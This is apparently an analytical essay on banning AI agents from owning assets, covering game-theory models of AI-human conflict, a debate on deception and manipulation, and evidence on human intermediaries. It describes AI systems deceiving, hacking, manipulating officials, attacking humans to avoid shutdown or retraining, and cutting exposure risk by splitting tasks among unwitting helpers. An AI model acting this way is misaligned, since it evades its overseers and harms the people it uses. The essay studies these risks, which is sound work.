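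Ball thinks the high cost of running language models is the only thing inherent in the technology that stops agents from copying themselves endlessly. Agents must earn money to cover it. Some will do gig work on platforms such as Upwork, but others will turn to crime because it sometimes pays better. They might hack companies or search existing datasets for evidence of people's affairs. A government that cracked down on all self-funding agents, including the law-abiding ones, would shut them out of the legitimate economy and "push them toward criminality". Ball compares this to the War on Drugs, a well-meant ban that he thinks made drug production, trafficking and use worse.

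Ball is writing about crime in general, but much of the crime that software can commit consists of getting people to do things. Qu and colleagues list spam, phishing and "social engineering" (tricking people into handing over access or information) among the shady uses that language models already have. An agent that supported itself this way would be practising the skills that opponents of a ban worry about.

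LoPucki was reassured by the idea that a program without legal standing would be stuck in the criminal economy, because this would limit what it could achieve. Ball thinks the same confinement is dangerous because of what the program would do to get by.

The drug comparison holds in two respects. Changing the law doesn't remove the need that drives the trade, since an agent must pay for computing every month whether or not it may lawfully earn the money. An imperfect crackdown also leaves behind those who are best at evading it. soniafpearson compares off-switches for AI to antibiotics, which spread resistance when they kill most but not all of the bacteria, and closing agents' accounts could have the same effect.

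The comparison with drug prohibition fails, or at least weakens, because an ownership ban leaves the service itself legal. Prohibition removes the legal source of the drug, but someone who wants an automated newsletter can still subscribe to one that a company owns, and has no particular reason to prefer an agent without an owner. A closer comparison would be a country where licensed shops sell alcohol and the law forbids only unlicensed stills.

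A second problem is that Ball himself expects competition to drive down the price of gig work until it provides only "subsistence" for the agents. An agent that barely covers its costs by lawful work loses little when a ban closes off that work, and it already had a financial reason to prefer crime. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking steady revenue may discover that illegal work pays far more, even if its creators meant no harm. A ban therefore changes the choice only for agents that would have earned more from lawful work than from crime, or that would have stayed lawful despite earning less.

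Some of the agents in this last group might respond to a ban by shutting down rather than turning to crime, since an agent trained to respect the law is unlikely to commit fraud. The ban would then leave fewer honest agents and the same number of criminal ones.

Ball is also arguing against a broader measure than an ownership ban, a ban on all self-funding agents. His alternative is fairly strict. Agents would carry permanent identifiers, and lawbreakers would lose access to the legitimate economy and have their assets frozen. By default, he wouldn't let an ownerless agent buy the houses on his street. He is "highly uncertain" how much agents would turn to crime if nobody intervened.

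### Share and number

Whether it matters that honest agents drop out depends on the difference between a group's share of a population and its size. A small model with invented numbers illustrates the difference.

Suppose there are 1,000 self-funding agents. A tenth of them are persuaders, which live by getting people to give them things, and the rest are producers, which live by selling work. In each round the number of persuaders grows by a factor of 1.2, whatever the law says. The number of producers grows by a factor of 1.3 if they may own assets and by only 1.05 if they may not, because it is harder for them to get paid. After *n* rounds, with *g* as the producers' growth factor, the persuaders' share is

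100 × 1.2ⁿ / (100 × 1.2ⁿ + 900 × *g*ⁿ).

After 20 rounds the share is about 62% under a ban and about 2% under direct ownership. This is a weaker argument against the ban than it looks, because the share doesn't show how many agents there are.

| After 20 rounds | Ban | Direct ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Room for everyone: persuaders | 3,834 | 3,834 |
| Room for everyone: producers | 2,388 | 171,045 |
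| Room for 1,000 agents: persuaders | 616 | 22 |
| Room for 1,000 agents: producers | 384 | 978 |

When there is room for every agent, an ownership ban doesn't add persuaders. It raises their share only by holding back producers, and nobody is more likely to meet a persuader than before. An official who gets messages from 3,834 persuaders faces the same risk whether or not 171,045 other agents are writing newsletters.

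In the last two rows, there is only enough computing power or money for 1,000 agents. After each round, the excess agents shut down, with each type losing agents in proportion to its numbers. The shares stay the same as before, but a larger share now means a larger number, so the ban produces 28 times as many persuaders. Harris also treats a type's absolute abundance separately from its fraction of the population. Pilgrim's market had a fixed limit too, with exactly twenty places at all times.

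So the argument depends on agents competing for a limited pool, and there is reason to think they would. soniafpearson expects agents to live in "meaningful scarcity", because competition among them would lower the price of what they sell and raise the price of computing power. People willing to lend an agent their name are probably scarce too, and under a ban every agent without an owner would need such a person.

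But companies want computing power too, not only agents without owners. If a ban stopped a producer from owning assets, a company could own the producer and go on selling its work. If companies took over all the producers in the model and kept them growing by 1.3 a round, persuaders would make up 2% under the ban as well, and the two columns would be identical. An ownership ban allows this, and many of its supporters would welcome it. The argument against the ban therefore also depends on companies leaving at least some of the producers' places empty.

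The results are also sensitive to the growth factors. If producers under a ban grow by a factor of 1.15 a round instead of 1.05, the persuaders' final share is 21% rather than 62%. The persuaders' factor of 1.2 may be the least plausible number, because it assumes that a ban doesn't affect them. Persuading someone to send money to an agent's own account is easier than persuading someone to open an account and hold the money for it. If that extra difficulty cut the persuaders' factor to 1.15 while the producers' was 1.05, there would be 1,637 persuaders after 20 rounds instead of 3,834. Their share would be 41%, still far above the 2% under direct ownership. If the ban instead drove persuaders to get better at recruiting and their factor rose to 1.25, there would be 8,674.

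Producers aren't necessarily harmless either. soniafpearson worries that letting agents hold capital would empower those that pursue it most ruthlessly. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) opposes the state laws as premature, but grants that property rights could help a rogue AI gather wealth and political power. It adds that a sufficiently powerful AI might manage this without legal status.

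### Fewer agents, but more persuasive ones

The first two rows of the table support a ban. When there is room for everyone, the ban cuts the total number of self-funding agents after 20 rounds from about 175,000 to about 6,200, a fall of 96%. That is a large gain if each agent carries some risk of doing harm.

Qu and colleagues support part of this objection, though they mean to show the limits of regulation. They think central control "affects prevalence, not existence", and that legal liability would deter careful developers but not anonymous or malicious ones. Self-funding agents are also already rare. An agent can fund itself only when its expected revenue covers the cost of its model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts, and Qu and colleagues found little evidence that agents can do this for long. They cite a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects on which leading agents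 completed about 2.5% of the work to a professional standard. Newer models probably do better, but even a ban that only raised these costs could keep many agents from breaking even.

Opponents reply that a few very persuasive systems may matter more than many less persuasive ones. Qu and colleagues write that "rarity does not imply irrelevance", and point to early malware and botnets, which looked like fringe problems but had lasting effects. An agent that can pay its own bills and copy itself faster than anyone takes the copies down could do harm out of proportion to its numbers. soniafpearson likewise expects that a very small minority of malicious or careless agents could wreak havoc, since destroying value is easier than creating it.

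We can use the model to test this reply. Suppose each producer does one unit of harm and each persuader does *h* units. With room for everyone, the number of persuaders is the same with or without the ban, so the ban reduces total harm however large *h* is, and the reply fails. With room for only 1,000 agents, the ban replaces 594 producers with 594 persuaders, so it increases total harm if *h* is even slightly greater than 1.

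The harm persuaders do relative to producers, *h*, matters most in the intermediate case, where the pool is limited but the ban also shrinks it, for example because fewer customers deal with ownerless agents. If the ban halves the room for self-funding agents, persuaders must be about 2.7 times as harmful as producers before the ban does more harm than good. If it removes 90% of the room, they must be about 24 times as harmful. If it removes more than about 96%, there are fewer persuaders with the ban than without it, so the ban cannot do more harm than good at any value of *h*.

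Taken to its limit, the reply no longer counts against the ban. If a few very persuasive systems can capture an institution, the 22 that survive under direct ownership may be able to as well. Opponents of the ban would then have to show that it makes the best persuaders better, as well as more common. That could happen if persuaders under a ban had to keep improving to beat each other in competing for the same few helpers, while under direct ownership most of their rivals would be agents that sell work and hardly try to charm anyone.

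## Would owning assets give AI less reason to manipulate people?

Opponents of an ownership ban assume that an agent with money hardly needs to win people over. It can rent a server at the advertised price or pay a courier, and it has assets to lose if someone catches it lying. If owners in fact need to win people over as much as agents without assets do, a ban would change the amount of manipulation much less.

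The most careful argument that owning property would make AI systems behave better is about war between humans and AI, so it needs some adapting to apply to manipulation.

### Why both sides attack

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model humans and AI systems as two players in a game. The AI systems in their model have goals that differ from ours, can reason strategically, and have "moderate" power, meaning that humans can't reliably control them but that a war with humans would still be damaging and risky for them. Current law makes such a system the property of the company that built it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%, and the police and courts will back the company. The AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to strike first against anyone who might side with the company.

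Each player can attack the other or ignore it. An attack by humans includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An attack by the AI includes anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals. In each cell below, the AI's payoff comes first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI ignores | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

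If humans ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. So the AI does better by attacking whatever humans do, and humans are in the same position. Both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. These payoffs depend on the assumption that striking first beats defending, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that some other payoffs would make peace easier. They chose the dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

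Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, since it already expects humans to shut it down. A legal right not to be deleted might help, but only with some payoffs. If humans promise not to delete the AI but keep it working for them, and it gets 1,500 by obeying, it would obey, because fighting would get it only 1,000. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such promise would work. Humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to keep it obedient, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring it. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, because whatever it gains, humans lose.

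### What contracts and property change

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries. A contract not to go to war would be worthless, because the winner would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for some computing power. Without property rights, the AI's owner could take whatever the AI had earned, so banning AIs from owning assets would defeat the whole proposal.

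In a single trade without contracts, a buyer who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5, while an honest buyer gets 3. With contracts, a court makes the cheat pay, so cheating earns only 2. Honest trade earns each side 3 a round for as long as both keep trading, whereas an attack earns 5,000 once and ends the game. After 1,667 rounds, honest trade has earned each side 5,001.

This comparison leaves out discounting, the lower value of gains that come later or may never come. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more rounds are needed, but that is too optimistic with their numbers. If each round is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is above 0.9994. If an AI saw a 0.1% chance in each round that humans would revoke its rights and leave it with nothing, it would value all its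 future trade at 3,000, and attacking would look better. The numbers are only illustrative, and gains from trade that grew over time could outweigh the discounting, but the peace depends on the AI trusting that its rights will last.

The effect of owning assets also depends on what the AI expects humans to do. Even with the rights in place, an AI that thinks humans are about to attack does better by attacking too, so mutual attack is still an equilibrium. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, before AI systems are dangerous, as a sign that humans intend to cooperate. They cite research on trade and peace among humans, including findings that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today, and that Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace.

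All of this is about violence. Manipulation hardly appears in the game because Salib and Goldstein treat humans as a single player, so the game can't include capture, in which an AI turns some humans against others.

The contract game also deals only with parties who fail to pay or deliver, while a manipulative seller usually does deliver. As a rough guide, if a court catches cheats with probability *p*, the game's payoff for cheating an honest partner is 2*p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 3*p*. This is less than the 3 from honest trade only if *p* is above two thirds. Courts might catch that share of unpaid bills, since creditors know when someone owes them money, but people often don't know when someone has manipulated them. A bad reputation would deter some of the cheating that courts miss, but only if the victims find out.

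### When rights make things worse

Salib and Goldstein accept that granting rights could raise the risk, if three things are all true:

1. The AI has moderate power when it gets the rights.
2. It can use them to become meaningfully more powerful.
3. It becomes so powerful that attacking humans would cost it almost nothing and trading with them would gain it nothing.

The rights would then have postponed the war until humans had no chance of winning it.

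How soon an AI stops gaining from trade with humans depends on what it is short of. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour will still pay an accountant $300 to do it, because her half hour is worth $500. Similarly, an AI that was better than humans at everything but short of chips might pay them to maintain its servers, since people don't need AI chips to live. An AI short of energy would have no such reason, because people need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein think it would be strongly inclined to seize the energy supply and let people starve.

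They suggest attaching duties to the rights. AI systems would have to disclose information to regulators, and couldn't improve themselves without human oversight or invest in weapons or political influence. The ban on investing in political influence suggests they expect an AI with money to see some use in it. Penalties would depend on how far a violation helped the AI become ungovernable, even if the violation hadn't yet harmed anyone. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems any right to reproduce, to improve themselves or to keep their affairs private.

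They aren't very worried about granting rights too early. They expect people to unite and take the rights away if an AI did something frightening, such as trying and failing to overpower humanity. That may be true of a failed attack. But an AI that spent ten years hiring lobbyists and making itself useful to ministers might never frighten anyone, and it would then have friends who opposed taking its rights away.

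### A stake in the legal order

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AI systems with property would want to protect the legal system that secures it, which would give them a reason to keep peace with humans even if human work became worthless. If some of them took everything that humans own, the rest would learn that their own property might be taken next. He compares this to Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could strip Alaskans of their rights by constitutional amendment, and could win a civil war if necessary. He thinks they don't, mainly because nobody would trust American property afterwards and the economy would collapse.

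Assadi says this argument would fail if a single AI had outgrown everybody else, because it would have no other owners to alarm. It would also fail if AI systems were extremely good at coordinating, since they could agree to rob humans and still respect one another's property, perhaps by simply dividing owners into AI and human. His argument therefore needs AI to develop gradually, with many different systems joining the human economy. He puts the chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself without new chips, at 5 to 10%, though he calls the estimates of research returns behind such forecasts extremely noisy.

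He also argues that if AI systems could demand wages, a company could recover its training costs only from systems that wanted to pay it back, so it would have more reason to solve alignment. That may be true, but an AI that wants to enrich the company that made it isn't necessarily honest with the company's customers.

The larger problem is that a stake in the legal order discourages an AI from stealing but not from trying to change the law. Landlords want secure title to their land, and they also want planning decisions to go their way. An AI could respect everyone's property while pressing for lower taxes and weaker oversight. Assadi points out that Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet doesn't take his ice cream. But if the two wanted different laws, the man's secure ownership of his ice cream wouldn't help him much.

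### Barnett and Byrnes on where to draw the line

Matthew Barnett comes closer to addressing manipulation in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. He argues that an AI without rights is at the mercy of whoever controls it, and so has reason to hide any goal that might get it shut down or modified. Humans would have to keep watching and outwitting it while it got better at evading them. If it could own property and make contracts, it might say what it wants and bargain for it.

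Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that this is like complaining that burglars sneak around at night and proposing to end the sneaking by giving them the money. In his view, competent agents look for deceptive strategies whenever they want something that others don't want them to have. Some AI systems barred from owning property will look for ways to own it anyway or to get the rule changed, and some that may own property will look for ways to do what is still forbidden, such as evading taxes or stockpiling weapons. Developers who could make an AI that doesn't want to stockpile weapons could also make one that doesn't want to own property.

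Barnett answered that whether agents with different goals deceive and fight each other depends on their incentives. If an AI of roughly human ability wants only to produce paperclips and can own property, it can buy or manufacture them openly. Fraud would risk deactivation, which means fewer paperclips. He made an exception for agents that want to steal for its own sake, but thinks they would be rare.

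Byrnes then softened his claim that such an AI "will act" deceptively, saying only that it would explore the option. But he kept his main point, that the paperclip AI can get some paperclips without property, more with property, and more still with property and a pandemic, since AI systems don't get sick. He imagined an AI that could double its net worth if the humans it worked with died, but had a 40% chance of getting caught. If it would lose everything when caught, its expected net worth from the gamble is 0.6 × 2, or 1.2 times what it already has, so it goes ahead.

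Byrnes's example generalizes. Suppose deceit would get an agent *m* times what it can get lawfully, and getting caught leaves it with nothing. Deceit then brings more on average if the chance of getting caught is below 1 − 1/*m*. For the AI in the pandemic example, *m* is 2 and the threshold is 50%. A 10% chance of getting caught is enough to deter an agent that can lawfully get 90% of what deceit would bring. If it can lawfully get only 10%, the chance must be 90%, and if it can get nothing lawfully, no risk will deter it.

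Byrnes is right that no line removes the motive to deceive, and that the possibility of deceit alone doesn't favor any particular line. But where the line is drawn affects how good enforcement has to be, which supports Barnett. Honesty is hard to enforce when a ban leaves an agent with no lawful way to pursue its goal.

How much an agent that owns property could still gain from deceit depends on how much it wants. An agent that wants to keep a newsletter running could get nearly everything it wants lawfully, but one that wants as many paperclips as possible might always be able to get far more by cheating, however rich it became. Barnett hasn't shown that property would leave most agents with little to gain from deceit.

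They also disagreed about why enforcement works. Byrnes thinks most police officers, judges and tax officials are honest because nearly everyone cares what people they respect think of them. If 99% of a population lacked that motive, someone would have to enforce the rules against the enforcers too. Barnett thinks such norms spread because cheating usually fails. When it succeeds, as when students began using ChatGPT for schoolwork, many people copy it until institutions change their rules. He used this example to show that institutions adapt, but it also shows that dishonesty can spread widely before they do.

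Another participant suggested that corporations are about as ruthless as future AI agents, and that people have nonetheless built institutions which mostly turn corporate ambition to good use. The reply was that corporations within those institutions still capture regulators, lobby for the right to pollute more and pay less tax, market cigarettes and opioids aggressively, and suppress data about harm. They do this while owning a great deal of property.

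### What owners still want from people

Having money removes some reasons to manipulate people. An agent that can pay its own server bill and openly hire a courier doesn't need a devoted follower or a false story about who the client is. In small dealings like these, the assumption that owners have less need to persuade people seems right.

Agents that own assets can also profit from persuasion. Rich companies still advertise, and some forms of persuasion are profitable only for the rich. Suppose a change in the tax rules would be worth 1% of an agent's assets, and a lobbyist charges $100,000 to try for it. An agent with $20,000 would gain only $200, so it has no reason to hire the lobbyist. An agent with $100 million would gain $1 million, so hiring the lobbyist is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 10%.

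Compounding can increase how much an agent that owns assets spends on influencing people. Suppose an agent owns $20,000 and earns 50% a year on it. It spends a tenth of its profit on advertising, lobbying and hired spokespeople, and reinvests the rest, so its wealth grows by 45% a year. Its spending on influence would start at $1,000 a year and grow at the same rate. A second agent, banned from owning assets, uses all of its $300 a month of computing, or $3,600 a year, to win over the people who pay for it. The first agent would be spending more than the second by the fifth year.

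| | Owner's wealth at start of year | Owner's spending on persuasion | Other agent's spending on persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $20,000 | $1,000 | $3,600 |
| Year 5 | about $88,000 | about $4,400 | $3,600 |
| Year 11 | about $822,000 | about $41,000 | $3,600 |

The owner never spends more than a tenth of its profit on persuasion, while the other agent does nothing but persuade. Yet by the eleventh year the owner spends over 11 times as much on persuasion as the other agent. It also doesn't need to be persuasive itself, because it can hire people who are.

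A 50% return is generous. At 20% a year, the owner wouldn't overtake the other agent until the fifteenth year. If competition left agents with only a subsistence income, as Ball expects for gig work, the owner would have no profit to reinvest and would never catch up. But agents that poor would also have little stake in the legal order and little to lose in court. Savings give an agent a reason to obey the law, but it can also spend them on changing the law. The agents that care most about money would presumably save the most.

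Salib and Goldstein would handle this by forbidding AI systems to buy political influence. Such a rule could work against open lobbying, which regulators can require people to disclose. It would be harder to apply to an AI that funds a research institute, advertises in newspapers that depend on the income, or employs many people in one politician's district. The officials the AI wanted to influence would also be the ones enforcing the rule.

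An agent may want things that aren't for sale, such as an inspector's approval, a favourable ruling, or an engineer's agreement not to switch it off. No honest official will sell these, so the agent has to persuade, manipulate or bribe someone. An agent that owns assets has at least as much reason to try as one that doesn't, since it has more to lose from an unfavourable decision, and it can afford to keep trying. Direct ownership would probably reduce the manipulation of ordinary helpers, but there is no good reason to expect it to reduce the manipulation of officials.

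An AI that owned assets would spend some of them on honest persuasion, such as accurate advertising. Ownership at least lets an AI pursue its interests honestly, which it can hardly do under a ban on AI ownership if it has to conceal who it is. Whether it would depends on whether honest methods work as well as dishonest ones.

### Stealing instead of asking

Opponents of a ban usually compare earning resources with persuading people to hand them over, but software can also steal them. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents under test had entered the computer systems of outside organisations, including Hugging Face's. The agents recruited no one, and they weren't seeking income, since the companies had set them tasks and were paying for their computing. The incidents are good evidence that agents can break into systems without human help, but weak evidence about what an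 agent running out of money would do.

Hacking matters for the claim that a ban on AI ownership leaves people as the main way to get resources. An agent that can't own anything might either win over a stranger or break into a badly protected server, whichever is easier. If breaking in is easier, a ban would favour agents that are good at hacking, which is a serious problem but not the one opponents of the ban describe. Persuasion and hacking overlap in social engineering. An agent can also use stolen computing power directly, which avoids the spending problem LoPucki described.

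The argument for direct ownership is probably stronger for theft than for manipulation. If the agent with $20,000 broke into a server to save a year's computing bill of $3,600, it would end up with 18% more than it has now. A chance of about 15% of getting caught is therefore enough to make the theft a bad bet, if a court could then take everything. An agent that owns nothing and can't pay next month's bill doesn't have this reason to hold back. Under a ban, an agent would be in that position only if no firm or person was willing to pay for it.

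## How often do human intermediaries refuse, report or get caught?

An agent that can't pay its bills and doesn't steal has to find people to help it. Supporters of an ownership ban expect enough of those people to refuse, go to the police or stay away for fear of prosecution. How many is enough depends partly on how many people the agent needs.

Suppose *n* people are already helping an agent, and each of them independently reports it with probability *p*. One helper keeps quiet with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them do with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that somebody reports the agent is therefore

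1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each of twenty helpers has a 5% chance of talking, the chance of exposure is 64%. The agent can lower that to about 10% by splitting up the work so that only two of them know enough to report anything. Choosing helpers so loyal that each has only a 0.5% chance of talking has the same effect, and doing both lowers the chance of exposure to about 1%.

| Chance that an informed helper reports | 2 informed helpers | 20 informed helpers |
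|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 64% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 10% |

Exposure depends on how many people understand the plan, which can be far fewer than the number who work on it.

### What splitting and loyalty cost the agent

A courier who doesn't know what is in the parcel can't improvise when a clerk asks about it, and splitting a job into twenty small errands instead of two large ones leaves more room for mistakes. Some jobs can't be split. For example, whoever holds the bank account sees the payments.

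Loyal helpers are also hard to find. Suppose one candidate in ten is loyal enough. To recruit twenty, the agent would have to sound out about 200 people. If each of the 200 has a 0.5% chance of reporting the conversation, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%, which is almost as high as with twenty unscreened helpers. The agent can avoid this only if it can judge people's loyalty without telling them about its plan. A system that already talks with many users every day might manage that, and users devoted to an AI persona might offer to help without being asked.

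The agent's risk of being reported also grows with time, because a nominee gets a new bank statement every month, whereas a courier learns one thing once. If a nominee has a 0.5% chance of reporting in any given month, the chance over three years is about 17%. With twenty such nominees acting independently, the chance that at least one reports is about 97%. Long plans that need several informed people are therefore hard to keep secret even when each person is very loyal.

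All these figures assume that the helpers decide independently, and they may not. An agent might choose twenty people likely to believe its cover story and tell them all the same one. In the extreme case, where all the helpers make the same decision, the chance of exposure is 5% however many there are. One arrest can also frighten the others into talking, but by then somebody has already exposed the plan.

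### Who exposes corporate fraud

Realistic values of *p* are hard to find because people who keep quiet don't appear in any record. Corporate fraud is one of the few areas where researchers have at least counted the people who spoke up. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) covers every reported fraud between 1996 and 2004 in American companies with more than $750 million in assets, and records who exposed each one. Employees exposed 19% of the cases, industry regulators 16%, auditors 14% and the media 14%. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the main American regulator of listed companies, exposed 6%.

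Employees exposed 19% of the cases, more than any other group. We can use the exposure formula to estimate roughly how likely each employee was to report. If ten employees knew about a typical fraud, each had about a 2% chance of reporting it. If fifty knew, the chance was about 0.4%. The number who knew is a guess, and the estimate could be wrong in either direction. Counting frauds that nobody discovered would lower it, while counting employees who would have spoken if a journalist hadn't got there first would raise it. Still, the 5% in the first example seems high for people whose livelihood depends on the organisation they would be reporting.

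Money seems to explain much of employees' reluctance to report fraud. Business Ethics (2010) quotes the conclusion of Dyck and colleagues that employees "seem to lose from whistle blowing" unless they can bring a *qui tam* suit, in which a private person presents evidence that someone has defrauded the government and may receive part of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues found that these rewards led to more detection without adding frivolous suits.

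A nominee, by contrast, can profit by keeping the agent's money. Keeping it stops the plan about as effectively as a report would, but it warns nobody, so the agent can start again with someone else.

The outsiders in this study may matter more for AI than the employees do. Auditors, regulators and financial journalists watch large companies, partly because the law requires it. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules, the share of frauds found by people with an explicit duty to look rose from 35% to just over 50%. An AI agent that runs on one person's bank account has no auditor, and probably no journalist has heard of it, so the bank may be the only outsider able to notice anything.

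### Firms that sell companies

An agent can also approach a firm instead of an individual. Corporate service providers set up companies for customers, often within days. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, says these firms must establish who their customers really are.

*Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, tested how firms respond to requests for anonymous companies. According to Zimmerman's summary in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, the researchers posed as 21 fictitious people and sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms in 180 countries, asking for such a company. They randomly varied the customer's background. Some customers claimed to come from a rich country with little corruption. Others claimed to work in government procurement in a highly corrupt country, or to be citizens of a country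 associated with terrorism who worked for an Islamic charity in Saudi Arabia.

Of the firms' replies, 48% failed to demand proper identification, and 22% asked for no identifying documents at all. Outside the United States, the emails had these results:

| Customer's background | Offer that broke the identity rule | Offer that met part of it | Offer that met it | Refusal | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
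| Low risk | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Corruption risk | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |

Firms ignored the riskier customers more often but didn't refuse them more often. American firms were far more lax. Of the 108 that offered the low-risk customer a company, only 3 asked for identification that met the standard.

An agent trying to get a company without showing identification needs only one careless firm. If 8.7% of approaches succeed and firms decide independently, 25 emails give it a 90% chance of at least one success. With the terrorism profile, the chance is still 75%. A language model can write 25 emails for almost nothing. One report might end a plan, but refusals protect the public only if nearly every firm refuses.

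The experiment doesn't show how often firms report suspicious customers. The researchers sorted the outcomes into silence, refusal and three degrees of compliance, so a firm that ignored the email but reported it to the police would have counted as silent.

Governments have tightened the rules since then, but Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) found no improvement in firms' performance, and think it may even have declined. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* compares the first round of the experiment with a second in 2020 and 2021, which drew on a pool of over 6,000 firms. They also found that firms were largely insensitive to how risky a customer looked. They attribute this to firms filling in the forms without thinking about the risk, a complaint that FATF's own leaders have made about banks. In 2019 its executive secretary, David Lewis, said there was "a 100% failure rate" in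 the preventive measures expected from banks.

Some findings from the same research are more encouraging for supporters of a ban. In the first round, an untraceable company was about three times as hard to get in a tax haven as in a rich country. Tax havens had come under heavy pressure to reform, and according to Zimmerman's summary, compliance is highest where governments regulate and audit these firms. Telling a firm what the law required had no significant effect. A rule that an AI system may act only through identified people would probably face the same difficulty, since it would depend on audits of the firms that identify those people.

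Catching the nominee may not lead to whoever gave the orders, either. The book describes an arms shipment from North Korea to Iran that a New Zealand shell company helped to hide. New Zealand law required the company to name only a single nominee director. A court convicted the director, Lu Zhang, on 74 counts, but the people behind the deal were still unknown and at large when the book came out. If an AI system had arranged the deal, the police would have found the same director and failed to trace the deal any further.

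### Mules and people recruited online

In crime, the closest equivalent to an agent's nominee is the money mule, who passes someone else's criminal proceeds through their own bank account. Police figures on mules can't be used to calculate *p*, because they include only people whom a bank or detective has noticed. No matching count exists of those who went unnoticed or turned the offer down.

Online job markets at least show how many people offer to work. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for physical tasks, such as collecting a parcel or photographing a building. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) reports that more than 590,000 people had registered by March, and that a co-founder said more than 5,500 jobs had been completed. That is about 107 registered people for every completed job. A *Wired* reporter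 who offered to work for $5 an hour still had no success. The reporter also noted that the founders of AI startups were closely steering some of the supposedly autonomous agents to promote their own companies.

So far there is little evidence of AI agents successfully hiring people in large numbers. A shortage of willing people isn't what holds them back, since hundreds of thousands have signed up and an agent can ask another if one turns a job down.

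Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded the 303 listings on public view on 20 February. About a third came through channels meant for software, although people can use those channels too. The median price was $25 per worker, and the median number of applications was 29. Between 12% and 17% of the listings looked like requests for help with some kind of abuse, depending on which of the study's conflicting totals is right. One, which Mehta and Deshkumar call textbook mule recruitment, offered $150 in cryptocurrency for each verified account on a financial platform and drew 35 applications. A request for help getting past one-time security codes drew 79, and one advertiser's offer to have people pose as someone else at work drew 72.

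Suspect jobs didn't put applicants off. It is less clear what those applicants would have gone on to do. Some may have applied for everything, and hirers filled at most 2.4% of the places on offer. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page for a listing and sent a screenshot as proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid. The data also can't show how often people reported listings, since any listing the site deleted after a complaint would be missing from the download.

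Crime and dubious work were common in online job markets before AI agents arrived. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary freelancing site, involved abuse such as creating fake accounts.

### What RentAHuman's workers can know

Workers on RentAHuman can't tell whether a person or an AI is hiring them. Each listing has a field for the type of hirer, but it was set to "human" in 300 of the 303 listings, including every one posted through the software channels.

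Hirers find out much more about workers than workers find out about them, because workers often have to prove their identity and hirers don't. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined the listings that searches returned on 31 May, nearly all of them from RentAHuman. Of 779 genuine task listings, 37.1% asked for a photograph as proof and 30.9% for proof of identity. A hirer who meant harm could use that information to threaten a worker who had second thoughts.

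JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian lawyer who signed up to see the site from a worker's side, asks who would be responsible for a crime committed through it. Suppose someone tells an agent to learn a particular person's daily routine. The agent pays one worker to note when that person leaves a certain building, another to photograph a second address in the afternoon, and a third to record which car is parked outside a third address at night. Each errand is harmless by itself, and only the agent and whoever instructed it put the answers together.

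Criminal liability usually depends on what the accused intended, knew or recklessly ignored. None of the three workers knew the purpose, so prosecutors would have little basis for a case against them. The agent has no legal identity. The person who deployed it may have given only a broad goal and never seen the listings, and the platform's terms may disclaim responsibility. Even a contract dispute over unpaid wages is hard to settle, because the other party could be the agent's developer, the company that owns the account or the platform itself.

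Splitting the work therefore weakens two of the safeguards at once, because a worker who doesn't understand the plan has nothing to report and little to fear from the law.

The platform is better placed than any worker to detect this, because all the errands pass through it unless the agent spreads them over several sites. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules, including one that catches listings that move the conversation to WhatsApp or Telegram. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, with one false alarm. Since the researchers wrote the rules after labelling the same listings, they would probably do worse on new listings, and a careful hirer could reword a request to avoid them. RentAHuman had no such screening at the time. Yet when the Iranian lawyer registered, the site told him that paid tasks weren't available in his country, so it can turn away whole groups of people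 when it has a reason to.

### Two maintainers who refused

Two well-documented refusals in 2026 came from volunteer maintainers of open-source software, which anyone may read, copy and propose changes to. Maintainers are gatekeepers because they decide which changes go in.

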